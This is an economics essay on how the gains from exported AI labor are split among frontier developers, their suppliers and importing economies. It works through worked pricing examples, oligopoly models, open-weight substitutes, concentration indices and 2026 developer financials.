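# Who captures the gains when a few firms export advanced AI labor

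## What is traded and how the gains are counted

AI labor is work done by AI systems that someone would otherwise pay a person to do. Frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models at a given time, sell it by usage or by subscription. When a developer in one country sells to a customer in another, the developer's country exports AI labor to the customer's country, the importing economy.

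Very few countries sell advanced AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how far states can build their own AI, calls the United States and China "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states." The two producers control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Latin America is a typical buyer. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) treats AI there as imported capital because the region's firms mostly buy technology rather than produce it.

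Buying AI labor from abroad may not look like foreign trade to the buyer. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives the example of an accounting firm that hands work to a foreign AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The firm's clients are still local, but part of each client's fee now goes abroad to pay for an imported service. Customer support, software and back-office work can be imported the same way. Older forms of offshoring sent such tasks to lower-paid workers abroad, and much of the payment went to their wages. With AI labor, the cost of doing one more task is mostly computing power, so it can be much further below the local wage.

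Most of the money so far comes from usage fees, which rise with the amount of work. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, earned about $3.8 billion of its nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue from usage fees and $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's draft prospectus. A little over a third of sales came from outside the United States.

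Official trade statistics measure exports of AI labor poorly. The BEA, the agency that compiles the US trade accounts, notes that computer services can reach foreign customers directly across the border or through a supplier's affiliates abroad. Some arrive inside goods, and some receipts are recorded as income instead of trade. It is also unclear how to classify AI labor. A draft chapter of the IMF's manual on balance of payments statistics classifies call centers by the service they provide, so a call center that provides computer support counts under computing. By that logic, an AI agent that keeps books might count as accounting. But a developer that sells metered access to a model also resembles a cloud computing supplier, which the IMF defines by remote access, supply on demand and measured use. Any estimate of who gains therefore has to rely on company accounts and economic models.

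### One task and its price

Suppose a bookkeeping task costs an accounting firm 100 when a local worker does it, and a foreign developer's model can do it to the same standard for 10 in computing costs. The developer's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is 10. The firm's outside option is to use the local worker for 100, so it will pay the developer at most 100.

The surplus is 90, the difference between the 100 the firm would otherwise spend and the 10 the work costs the developer. Any price between 10 and 100 makes both sides better off. At a price of 30, the firm saves 70 and the developer gains 20. At 80, the firm saves 20 and the developer gains 70. The technology and the work are the same in both cases, and the surplus is divided differently only because the price is different.

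Levy Yeyati puts this into a simple rule. Let *s* be the supplier's share of the surplus, between 0 and 1. Without taxes, the price is then

price = *s* × 100 + (1 − *s*) × 10.

When *s* is 0, the task sells at cost. When *s* is one half, the price is 55, and as *s* approaches 1 the buyer saves almost nothing. Levy Yeyati has no data on actual shares and so tries a range of values. The rule doesn't explain why the gains are divided as they are, but outside options explain much of it. If a second developer offers the same work for 30, the firm will not pay the first one 55. If the first developer could earn 40 by using the same chips for another customer, it will not sell for 30.

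The markup is the gap between price and marginal cost, which is 45 at a price of 55. Part of it pays for training the model, which the developer had to do before it could sell anything. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, describe digital technologies in general as requiring large investments up front and then having low costs of use. Suppose training and research cost 20 for each task the developer eventually sells. Then 20 of the markup recovers those costs and the remaining 25 is rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring the service to market. A developer that always charged its marginal cost of 10 would go bankrupt. A high markup is therefore weak evidence of high rent unless one also knows the fixed costs and how many sales they will be spread over.

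The price of AI labor affects a country through its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. If a country pays for its imports by selling shirts at 5 each, it must sell 16 shirts to buy a task priced at 80 and six to buy one priced at 30. If the price of shirts falls to 3, it must sell ten to buy the cheaper task. Importers of AI labor could see both prices fall at once, since Athey and Scott Morton expect that worldwide adoption may push down the prices of exports that used to need a lot of labor. In the simplest version of their model, a small rise in the price of AI lowers national income in proportion to the quantity imported, so a country that buys ten million tasks a year loses about ten million for each increase of 1 in the price.

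### Why output per worker can rise while income falls

In the accounting firm example, the firm charges a client 150 for a set of accounts. The bookkeeper earns 100 and the owner, who checks the work, keeps 50. Domestic value added is the value of what the country produces minus the inputs bought to produce it, including those from abroad. If we ignore rent, paper and other purchases, it is 150 here. Two people produced the accounts, so output per worker is 75.

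Now the owner buys the bookkeeping from abroad for 55 and lets the bookkeeper go. The client still pays 150, but the firm now has one worker instead of two, so its output per worker doubles. Value added per worker, which subtracts the import, rises from 75 to 95, but the firm's total value added falls from 150 to 95. National income changes by the value of the bookkeeper's new work minus the price of the import. If the bookkeeper finds other work that adds 100, national income rises by 45, which is the amount the firm saves. If the new work adds only 60, it rises by 5, and if the bookkeeper finds no work, it falls by 55.

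| Price of the task | Firm's saving | Developer's markup | Change in national income if the bookkeeper's new work adds 100 | If it adds 60 | If there is no new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10 | +80 | +40 | −20 |
| 55 | 45 | 45 | +45 | +5 | −55 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | +10 | −30 | −90 |

The firm saves money in every row, so it always adopts, even where the country ends up poorer. Athey and Scott Morton point out more generally that adopting firms don't take into account their effect on wages or the fact that their payments leave the economy. The surplus of 90 counts the whole wage of 100 as a cost avoided. That is correct for the firm, but the country saves only to the extent that the bookkeeper's time goes to something else of value.

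National income can fall while output per worker rises, even without unemployment. If the imported AI labor costs 90 and a new job adds 60, two people work and produce 210 in total, or 105 each, up from 75. But 90 of that goes abroad, so national income falls from 150 to 120.

These sums leave out anything the firm might do with its lower costs. If it takes on more clients, especially foreign ones, some of the lost income returns, which is why Levy Yeyati treats exporters separately from firms that sell only at home. Competition may also force accountants to pass their savings on to clients through lower prices, in which case residents can sometimes buy more even though they earn less.

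### Who can receive the gains

The gains could go to the developers, their chip and cloud suppliers, the exporting state, shareholders anywhere in the world, the buying firms, those firms' customers and workers, and the importing state. Following the payment of 55 shows how each could gain.

A cloud company that resells a developer's models may keep part of what customers pay. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, as 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, reports from the prospectus. At that rate a reseller would take about 9 of the 55. Another 10 pays for computing, and that price may include markups for both the cloud company and the chipmaker that supplies it. The same firm can collect in several ways. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic's computing power, resell its models and own stakes in it, according to Rijo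 (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Suppliers can also do well while the developer loses money. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in 2025 was $7.33 billion, well above its revenue from customers, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

The developer uses what is left to pay its staff, cover its past training costs and pay taxes to the exporting state, and shareholders own the remainder. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned Nasdaq listing, shows how far ownership can be separated from control. Strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with full economic rights and almost no votes. A company that the founders organized will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the voting power on matters put to stockholders but no economic rights.

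The other 45 stays in the buying economy, at least at first. The accounting firm keeps it as profit if it faces little competition. Its clients get it if rival firms buy the same AI and fees fall. Remaining staff may get some of it as higher pay if the AI makes them more valuable. The importing state can tax profits, wages, consumption or the AI purchases themselves.

### A firm's gain and its country's gain

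A profitable developer's home country therefore gains less than the developer's total sales. Suppose 4 of the 10 spent on computing pays for foreign chips, and foreign shareholders are entitled to 10 of the 25 in rent. If the remaining costs are domestic, the exporting country keeps 41 of the 55.

A large amount of the main exporting country's spending on AI becomes income for hardware manufacturers elsewhere. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, calculates that without the AI boom the US deficit in goods trade would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025. This is a simple accounting exercise, and it does not mean that the United States lost $200 billion, since it got equipment in return. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) ranks economies by the range and sophistication of the AI-enabling goods in which they specialize, and puts Japan, China, Germany, the United States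 and Taiwan at the top, though many of those goods also have other uses. A country that pays for imported AI labor can therefore also earn money by exporting the machines used to produce it.

The gains may also bypass most people in the exporting country. Athey and Scott Morton model an economy that imports AI, but suggest that the model may also approximate one where domestic firms' profits do not circulate widely. A bookkeeper in Ohio who loses work to a Californian AI model gets none of the developer's profits unless she owns shares or receives some of the money through taxes and public spending. Ohio's accounting firms and their clients gain or lose depending on the price of AI, just as those in Brazil do.

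### The split and the size of the total

We still need to explain how concentration among sellers changes the split. If three developers can do the bookkeeping task instead of thirty, how much of the 90 moves from the buying economy to the developers, and how much of that do they pass on to suppliers, shareholders and their home state? Until recently, economists had few tools for answering this. Goldfarb and Trefler (2017), in *AI and International Trade*, recognized that AI has economies of scale, both from data and from the fixed cost of building a research team, but found no trade model that captured them in the form they take in AI. Athey and Scott Morton later modeled an AI supplier with market power that sets its own price, and compared the outcome with competition.

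The size of the total gain is a separate question from how it is divided. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimates how exposed each country's workforce is to frontier AI by combining estimates for individual occupations with each country's employment statistics by occupation. Exposure indicates that AI could raise productivity, but does not guarantee it. The paper also cites a study of a large call center where generative AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent. Such figures help estimate the surplus, but a country's gain also depends on the share it keeps. A country that buys 1,000 of the bookkeeping tasks and keeps 10 percent of the surplus gains 9,000, while one that buys only 200 and keeps 60 percent gains 10,800. Both figures assume that displaced workers find equally valuable work.

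The developer's pricing can also reduce the total gains. Suppose a local worker does a simple task for 40 and the model could do it for 10, a potential surplus of 30. If the developer charges every customer 55 for both this task and a harder one, customers will keep using the local worker for the simple one, and nobody will gain the 30.

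## How the number of sellers and the buyer's alternatives set the price

To see how competition changes both the split and the total, suppose buyers in an importing economy could use AI labor for many tasks of different value. The most valuable task is worth 100 to its buyer, and each further task is worth 1 less than the one before. At a price *P*, buyers purchase every task worth at least *P*, so the quantity *Q* follows from

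*P* = 100 − *Q*.

Each task again costs the seller 10 in compute. At a price of 10, buyers would purchase 90 tasks, and their surplus would fall from 90 on the most valuable task to zero on the last. The total surplus is half of 90 × 90, or 4,050, and no other price produces more. The shares below are percentages of that 4,050.

### From one seller to many

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price *P* earns (*P* − 10) × (100 − *P*). Its earnings are highest at a price of 55, where it sells 45 tasks at a markup of 45 and earns 2,025, which is 50 percent of the possible surplus. Buyers pay 55 for tasks worth between 55 and 100, which leaves them 25 percent. Nobody gains the remaining 25 percent, because buyers do without 45 tasks that are worth more than they cost to supply.

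In the model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, several sellers each decide how much to supply, and the price settles where buyers will take all of it. If the other sellers supply *Y* tasks, a seller that supplies *q* earns *q* × (90 − *Y* − *q*), which is largest when *q* is half of 90 − *Y*. When *n* identical sellers all follow this rule, each supplies 90/(*n* + 1) tasks and the price is

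*P* = 10 + 90/(*n* + 1).

Buyers then get (*n*/(*n* + 1))² of the surplus, the sellers together get 2*n*/(*n* + 1)², and the remaining 1/(*n* + 1)² is lost. The price falls as *n* rises because each seller has less reason to limit its supply. Supplying more work lowers the price for every seller, and with many sellers most of that loss falls on rivals.

| Sellers | Price | Buyers' share | Sellers' share | Surplus nobody gains |
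|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 40 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | 32.5 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 5 | 25 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 10 | 18.2 | 83% | 17% | 1% |
| 30 | 12.9 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

Sellers get 38 percent of the surplus when there are three developers and 6 percent when there are thirty. Most of the benefit of competition comes from the first few added sellers. A second seller lowers the price by 15 and a third by another 7.5, but a tenth lowers it by less than 1.

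Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, found a similar pattern in 202 isolated local markets in the United States. They rarely had price data, so they compared how many residents it took to support one, two or more firms in trades such as medicine, pharmacy and plumbing. If two firms need more than twice as many residents as one, each probably earns less per customer, which suggests that competition has cut margins. Almost all of the change came when the second and third firms entered. In the one trade with price data, prices then leveled off above those in a competitive urban market, whereas in Cournot's model they would have kept falling slowly toward cost.

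### When sellers compete on price

Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that sellers usually set prices, not quantities. Suppose two identical developers both charge 40 and split 60 tasks, so that each earns 900. Either could charge 39 instead, sell all 61 tasks that buyers want at that price, and earn 1,769. Its rival would then charge less than 39, and the undercutting would continue until the price fell to 10, the cost of performing a task. Buyers would then receive the entire gain of 4,050, and adding a third seller would not lower the price further.

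Two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost only if their products are identical, buyers move at once to the cheapest seller, and each seller can serve the whole market. Generic medicines should come close to meeting these conditions, since they are copies of the same drug, but two sellers are not enough for them. Conrad and Lutter (2019), in *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, a report from the US Food and Drug Administration, linked lower prices to a larger number of makers. With one maker, the generic cost 39 percent less than the brand had cost before, and with six or more it cost over 95 percent less, according to FDAnews' *FDA Flags Link Between Generic Competition and Lower Drug Prices*. European Pharmaceutical Review reports the agency's figure for two makers as 54 percent less. In Medicare data from 2007 to 2022, prices fell more slowly as the number of competitors grew.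 ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from a research office of the US health department, reports declines of 20 percent with about three competitors and 70 to 80 percent with ten or more. Larger markets may attract more makers and also have lower prices for other reasons, so these figures don't isolate the effect of one more seller.

Hosting of open-weight models provides a closer test, because any company with suitable chips can run the same model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. More than 20 companies hosted some open-weight models, yet their prices for the same model often differed widely, partly because faster hosts charged more. In the preferred estimates, a host that cut its price by 1 percent gained only slightly more than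 1 percent in usage, whereas in Bertrand's model it would have taken the whole market. Because the estimates rely on day-to-day price changes, they may understate how much usage would shift if a price gap lasted.

### When a weaker substitute caps the price

Now suppose there is only one frontier developer, but buyers could also use an open-weight model that does the same work at an effective cost of 30. The effective cost includes running the model, setting it up, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. Nobody will pay the monopolist more than 30, so it charges 30 or slightly less. Economists call this limit pricing. The monopolist sells 70 tasks and earns 1,400, which is 35 percent of the surplus. Buyers keep 60 percent, and only 5 percent is lost.

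Buyers do better here than with three Cournot sellers and no substitute, even though one company makes every sale. Adding a second or third frontier developer would not lower the price in Cournot's model, because without the substitute two firms would charge 40 and three would charge 32.5, both above the current price. A fourth would lower the price only to 28. The best alternative can therefore matter more than the number of firms. If its effective cost were 20, buyers would keep 79 percent, and if it were 50, they would keep 31 percent. Above 55 it would make no difference, since the monopolist would charge 55 even without a substitute.

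*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the economics of AI usage, likewise says that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge even if no customers leave. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that cheaper open-weight models cap frontier prices. A substitute's small market share is therefore weak evidence that it has little effect on prices, since the substitute in the example limits the price with no market share at all.

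An open-weight model's effective cost can be much higher than its advertised price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, but accounted for less than 30 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter. Many customers evidently saw other costs or shortcomings. Suppose the effective cost is 30, with 5 for running the model and 25 for checking and correcting its output. Halving the running cost would lower the price ceiling only to 27.5, while halving the cost of checking and correction would lower it to 17.5.

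Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter usage in January 2026 to 23 percent in July, although the amount of work they did nearly tripled. The shift may be smaller elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers include an unusually large number of startups and programmers. At least among these customers, open-weight and other rival models seem to have become the better buy for a growing amount of work.

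The price ceiling also differs between buyers. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which low-value users move to a cheap open model, high-value users stay with the premium one, and the premium seller cuts prices mainly for the users in between. An open-weight model sets no ceiling for work that only a frontier model can do. How much work falls into this category is disputed. A reader who had co-written a proposal for a European AI institute cited a US government evaluation in replying to Garicano and Saa-Requejo that Chinese open models were falling further behind. Taboga sees no tendency for closed models to pull away. If the reader is right, developers could keep charging something like a monopoly price for the hardest work while routine work becomes cheap.

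### Limited computing capacity

Undercutting a rival is profitable only if the seller can serve the customers it attracts. In *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (1983), Kreps and Scheinkman modeled two firms that each build capacity, see what the other has built, and then name a price. They showed that the outcome is Cournot's, even though the firms compete on price as Bertrand assumed.

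Suppose the 10 in our example is the cost of building capacity for one task, and each firm builds enough for 30. At a price of 40, buyers want exactly 60 tasks. A firm that cuts its price to 39 attracts more orders but cannot fill them, so it only loses revenue. A firm that charges 41 sells 29 tasks, and its revenue falls from 1,200 to 1,189. Neither firm would have gained by building more capacity. A firm with capacity for 35 tasks would have pushed the price down to 35 and earned a profit of 875 instead of 900.

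The result also holds when firms pay to run their capacity as well as to build it, even if building is a small part of the total cost. But it depends on the assumption that the customers who value the product most buy first from the cheaper firm. Kreps and Scheinkman did not present their model as an accurate description of any real industry, and thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right. *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2000) extended the model to more than two firms and let them exceed their capacity at an extra cost per unit. If that extra cost is higher than the Cournot price, the Cournot outcome remains. A developer that can cheaply rent more chips at short notice therefore has less protection from a price war.

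A shortage of computing power can limit a new competitor. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Taboga called it a near-frontier model "priced like one," unlike DeepSeek's R1, which had become famous for its very low price a year and a half earlier. Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its available computing power, so a lower price would only have added demand it could not meet.

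If compute is scarce enough, adding sellers does not help buyers. Suppose all developers together have enough chips for only 45 tasks. The price is 55 whether there are two developers or thirty, since at any lower price they would get more orders than they could fill. The markup may go to whoever owns or makes the chips. This is one reason Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect chipmakers to do better than developers.

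### Differences in quality and the cost of switching

When products differ, price competition stops before prices reach cost. Suppose a rival's model makes errors that cost the buyer 15 per task to fix. Even if the rival sells at its cost of 10, the buyer pays 25 in total, so the better developer can also charge 25. It earns 28 percent of the surplus and buyers keep 69 percent, the same shares as with five identical Cournot sellers. Its markup of 15 equals its quality advantage and disappears if the rival catches up.

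Several developers can each charge well above cost, even if none is best at everything, as long as each has customers who strongly prefer its model. Demirer and colleagues found that different models led in different uses, such as programming and marketing. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took usage from older versions of Sonnet, which suggests that many of Anthropic's customers did not regard other companies' models as close substitutes.

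Switching costs have a similar effect. If moving to an equally good rival costs a firm the equivalent of 15 per task, its current supplier can charge 25 when the rival charges 10. Unlike a quality advantage, switching costs give a supplier no power over new customers, and developers may offer them low prices to charge more later.

The size of switching costs for AI labor is unclear. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe switching as a change of configuration, since a program can send text to one model as easily as to another. Taboga lists what customers may have to rebuild, including conversation histories, access permissions, tests, and the tools that connect AI agents to a firm's software. But he also cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Demirer and colleagues examined Microsoft's data on business customers and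 found that most firms use a single model in any given month. This could reflect lock-in or just a preference for one model.

Another study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more, and concluded that closed providers retain pricing power. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so the finding is better evidence of differences in quality than of indifference to price. If a developer's own customers responded so weakly to its price, it could earn more by raising the price, because it would lose almost no sales.

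### Training costs and the number of sellers

The number of sellers, taken as given so far, depends partly on how much they can earn. Suppose each developer must spend 500 on training to compete. Three Cournot sellers earn 506 each before training costs. Together they receive 38 percent of the surplus, but almost all of that pays for training, leaving less than 1 percent of the surplus as rent. If a fourth developer entered, each would earn only 324 before training costs and lose money. If training costs rose to 600, only two developers could survive, and the price would be 40.

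Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. They think this forces developers to reinvest whatever they earn to avoid falling behind. They compare developers to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and needed a rescue by 1980. Rising costs need not reduce the number of developers if demand grows just as fast.

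Fierce price competition can also leave the market with a single seller. If two developers expect competition to push the price down to 10, neither can recover its training costs, so the second has no reason to train a model and the remaining developer could charge 55. Bresnahan and Reiss note that Bertrand competition makes a market with fixed costs a natural monopoly. A cheap substitute can discourage investment too. If the open-weight model's effective cost were 15, even a sole frontier developer would earn only 425, too little to cover a training cost of 500.

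Having more developers also means more spending on training similar models. After subtracting training costs of 500 per developer, the total gain to buyers and sellers is about 2,538 with one developer, 2,600 with two and 2,297 with three. The importing economy still does best with three, because its buyers gain 1,013 with one developer, 1,800 with two and 2,278 with three. The best number of developers for the world as a whole may therefore be smaller than the best number for buyers.

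### Access fees and prices for individual buyers

The monopolist's 50 percent is the most it can get if it charges the same price for every task. Oi (1971), in *A Disneyland Dilemma*, showed how it could get more, with the example of an amusement park that charges for admission and for each ride. If all visitors are alike, the park earns the most by selling rides at marginal cost and setting the admission fee equal to each visitor's entire gain from the rides.

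In the AI example, suppose the 90 tasks worth buying at cost belong to ten identical accounting firms, each with nine. The developer sells each task at its cost of 10 and charges each firm an access fee just under 405, the firm's total gain from buying at that price. The firms still buy all 90 tasks, but the developer takes nearly all of the 4,050 gain. It could do the same without an access fee by charging each buyer exactly what each task is worth to it. The buying economy can therefore gain almost nothing even when pricing leads to the best use of the technology.

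The developer can't take as much if buyers differ and all face the same terms. Suppose one firm accounts for 40 percent of demand at every price and another for 60 percent. The smaller firm will leave if the fee exceeds its gain, so the developer's best terms are a price of 25 per task and a fee of 1,125 for each firm. The developer then gets 83 percent of the surplus, the larger firm gets 14 percent and the smaller firm gets nothing. If the smaller firm accounts for only 25 percent of demand, the developer earns more by setting a fee that drives it away and takes the larger firm's entire gain.

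The seller must also prevent resale. Otherwise, one firm could pay the access fee and supply the others at 11 per task. The seller must know roughly what its customers would pay, too. Oi thought charging each customer a different fee would probably have been illegal.

A substitute protects buyers even from a seller that can overcome all these obstacles. Buyers could gain 2,450 by using the open-weight model at 30, so no fee or individual price set by the frontier developer can leave them with less. The developer can take at most the remaining 1,600, up from 1,400 with a single price. The extra 200 comes from work that buyers would not have bought at the single price.

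Developers may not be trying to extract this much yet. The Toulouse School of Economics interprets simple charges per unit of use as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, today's pricing is weak evidence of how they would charge once growth slowed.

### One AI seller and the German factories

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson imagines that US companies have AI systems that can do all cognitive work, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. The AI instructs workers in Germany on how to use their existing machines to build better products, such as robots. A single US seller might charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains from trade. If several US companies compete, the German companies that provide the physical inputs might capture most of the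 gains instead. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves open whether US companies could capture most of the gains even with production abroad.

If the factories are the buyers in our example, a single seller that charges them all the same price gets 50 percent of the possible surplus, or two thirds of the gains that trade actually produces. This fits Davidson's "most," though the factories keep the other third. To take nearly everything, the seller would need access fees or separate contracts. Those may be easier to arrange with factories than with small accounting firms, because industrial customers already negotiate large contracts and the seller could learn what an AI system is worth to them when it plans their production.

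The prediction for a single seller also depends on the factories having no good alternative. If German companies could run an open-weight model at an effective cost of 30, they would keep at least 60 percent of the surplus however the US company set its prices. A Chinese developer could also provide the alternative. Davidson notes that if the US government banned sales abroad, US developers might lose business to Chinese ones.

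How much the factories gain from competition among sellers depends heavily on how the sellers compete. If two sellers compete by choosing quantities (Cournot competition), they split the actual gains equally with the factories, and with three sellers the factories get more than half. If two sellers compete by setting prices (Bertrand competition), the factories get all the gains. But even several sellers could keep a large share if chips are scarce, if each developer's AI suits different factories, if switching would mean reorganizing production, or if the sellers agreed not to undercut one another. Davidson's argument is strongest when AI labor is abundant and interchangeable and physical inputs are scarce.

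The factories must also be hard to replace. If many countries have similar factories and access to the same AI, those factories will compete to sell robots, and lower prices will pass much of the gain to customers. A sole AI seller could also ask factories in several countries to bid for its services. German companies would then keep only the extra value that their machines and workers could add over those of the next-best factory.

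## How concentrated the AI industry is and where its profits go

With three identical sellers, Cournot's model gives buyers 56 percent of the surplus, and with thirty it gives them 94 percent. Real developers differ greatly in size, so it isn't enough to count them. US antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which squares each seller's share of the market and adds up the results:

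HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Each share *s* is a number between 0 and 1. A monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score 3,333. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would have the same score. If one firm has 71 percent of sales and 29 others have 1 percent each, the score is 5,070, about the same as for two equal firms. The agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, the equivalent of about 5.6 equal firms.

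In Cournot's model, if demand responds equally to price in two markets and one has twice the HHI of the other, its sellers' average markup is twice as large a share of the price. This relationship doesn't hold when something other than rival sellers limits the price. In the earlier example, the lone developer that faced an open-weight substitute would have an HHI of 10,000, yet it charged only 30, less than the 32.5 that three equal rivals would have charged without a substitute.

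### Developers, users and countries

*Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain (Akimitsu 2026), measures the industry's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, the HHI is about 490, the same as for twenty equal developers. Based on use on the OpenRouter marketplace on July 20, 2026, it is 1,149, the same as for about nine, and the largest provider had 19 percent of use. But when released models are grouped by their developers' nationality, concentration is higher, with an HHI that rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, the same as for fewer than two equal countries.

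These scores are compatible. If two countries each had ten equal developers, the HHI would be 500 by developer and 5,000 by country. Buyers could still get low prices if all twenty competed. The country score matters more for what governments can do, because a government can tax or restrict every developer in its territory at once.

Part of the recent increase may be due to chance in a small sample. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68, which implies an index a little above 4,000. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models through July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, six and one among three countries would produce exactly 5,539. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200.

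Releases and use are both poor measures of sales. A count of releases gives an obscure model the same weight as a bestseller. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and counts cheap tokens the same as expensive ones. In July, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and US developers had 33 percent. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare a Chinese model that costs $1.15 per million tokens with an American one that costs $25. If all Chinese and American models had those prices, Chinese models would receive only about 8 percent of the spending. The true share is probably higher, since many American models cost much less than $25.

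### The claim that three providers have 88 percent

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) presents a much more concentrated market, in which three providers account for about 88 percent of US enterprises' use of AI models through APIs, which let a company's software call a model. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, argues that this gives a few firms substantial power over prices and that open-weight models can counter it. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in this argument.

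The figure comes from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. Menlo has an interest too, because it has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). Menlo's earlier *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Anthropic's share of enterprise use at 32 percent, OpenAI's at 25 percent and Google's at 20 percent, for a total of 77 percent. It relied on a survey of 150 technical decision-makers at companies already building AI applications.

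Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, reports a similar combined market share for the same three companies in September 2025, about 76 percent. But it ranks OpenAI first, with 55 percent, and puts Anthropic at only 7 percent, while the other source ranks a different company first.

If three providers do have 88 percent, the HHI is at least 2,580, however they divide it. The table compares this with other scores for the industry and its suppliers. The Menlo and Langfuse scores are calculated here from the shares each published.

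| What is counted | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by developer (Akimitsu) | about 490 | 20 |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud computing (Akimitsu) | 1,410 | 7 |
| Enterprise use, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | about 2,130 | 5 |
| Enterprise use, late 2025, if three firms have 88% (Menlo Ventures) | at least 2,580 | at most 4 |
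| Use by Langfuse's customers, September 2025 (Langfuse) | about 3,280 | 3 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips (Akimitsu) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Models released in early 2026, by country (Akimitsu) | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging (Akimitsu) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips (Akimitsu) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Different buyers may effectively be in different markets. A startup willing to try any model on OpenRouter can choose among many sellers, while a bank that approves only three suppliers can choose among only those three. But unapproved suppliers still matter if the bank could approve a fourth when prices rose. The 88 percent figure shows where companies buy now, and is much weaker evidence of how much more they would pay before switching suppliers.

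### What developers earn

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.56 billion and operating income of $974 million, or about 8 percent of revenue. Rijo reports, citing the company's October prospectus, that compute and infrastructure costs equaled 48 percent of revenue, down from 251 percent in early 2025. Other costs were about 44 percent.

Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, even though revenue rose to $17.0 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts, and on $2 billion in charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

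*Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or 58 percent of revenue. Revenue was thus 1.72 times that spending. Some of the spending went to developing models instead of serving customers, so the price of a typical task was probably an even larger multiple of its marginal cost. Anthropic can charge this large markup and still earn no rent if the cost of developing models absorbs it.

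OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50 percent from the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. That figure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, excluding share-based pay.

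| Company and quarter | Revenue | Profit or loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion (operating) | 8% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion (operating) | −3% |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted operating) | −109% |
| Nvidia, quarter reported in November 2026 | $115.8 billion | +$65.3 billion (net) | 56% |

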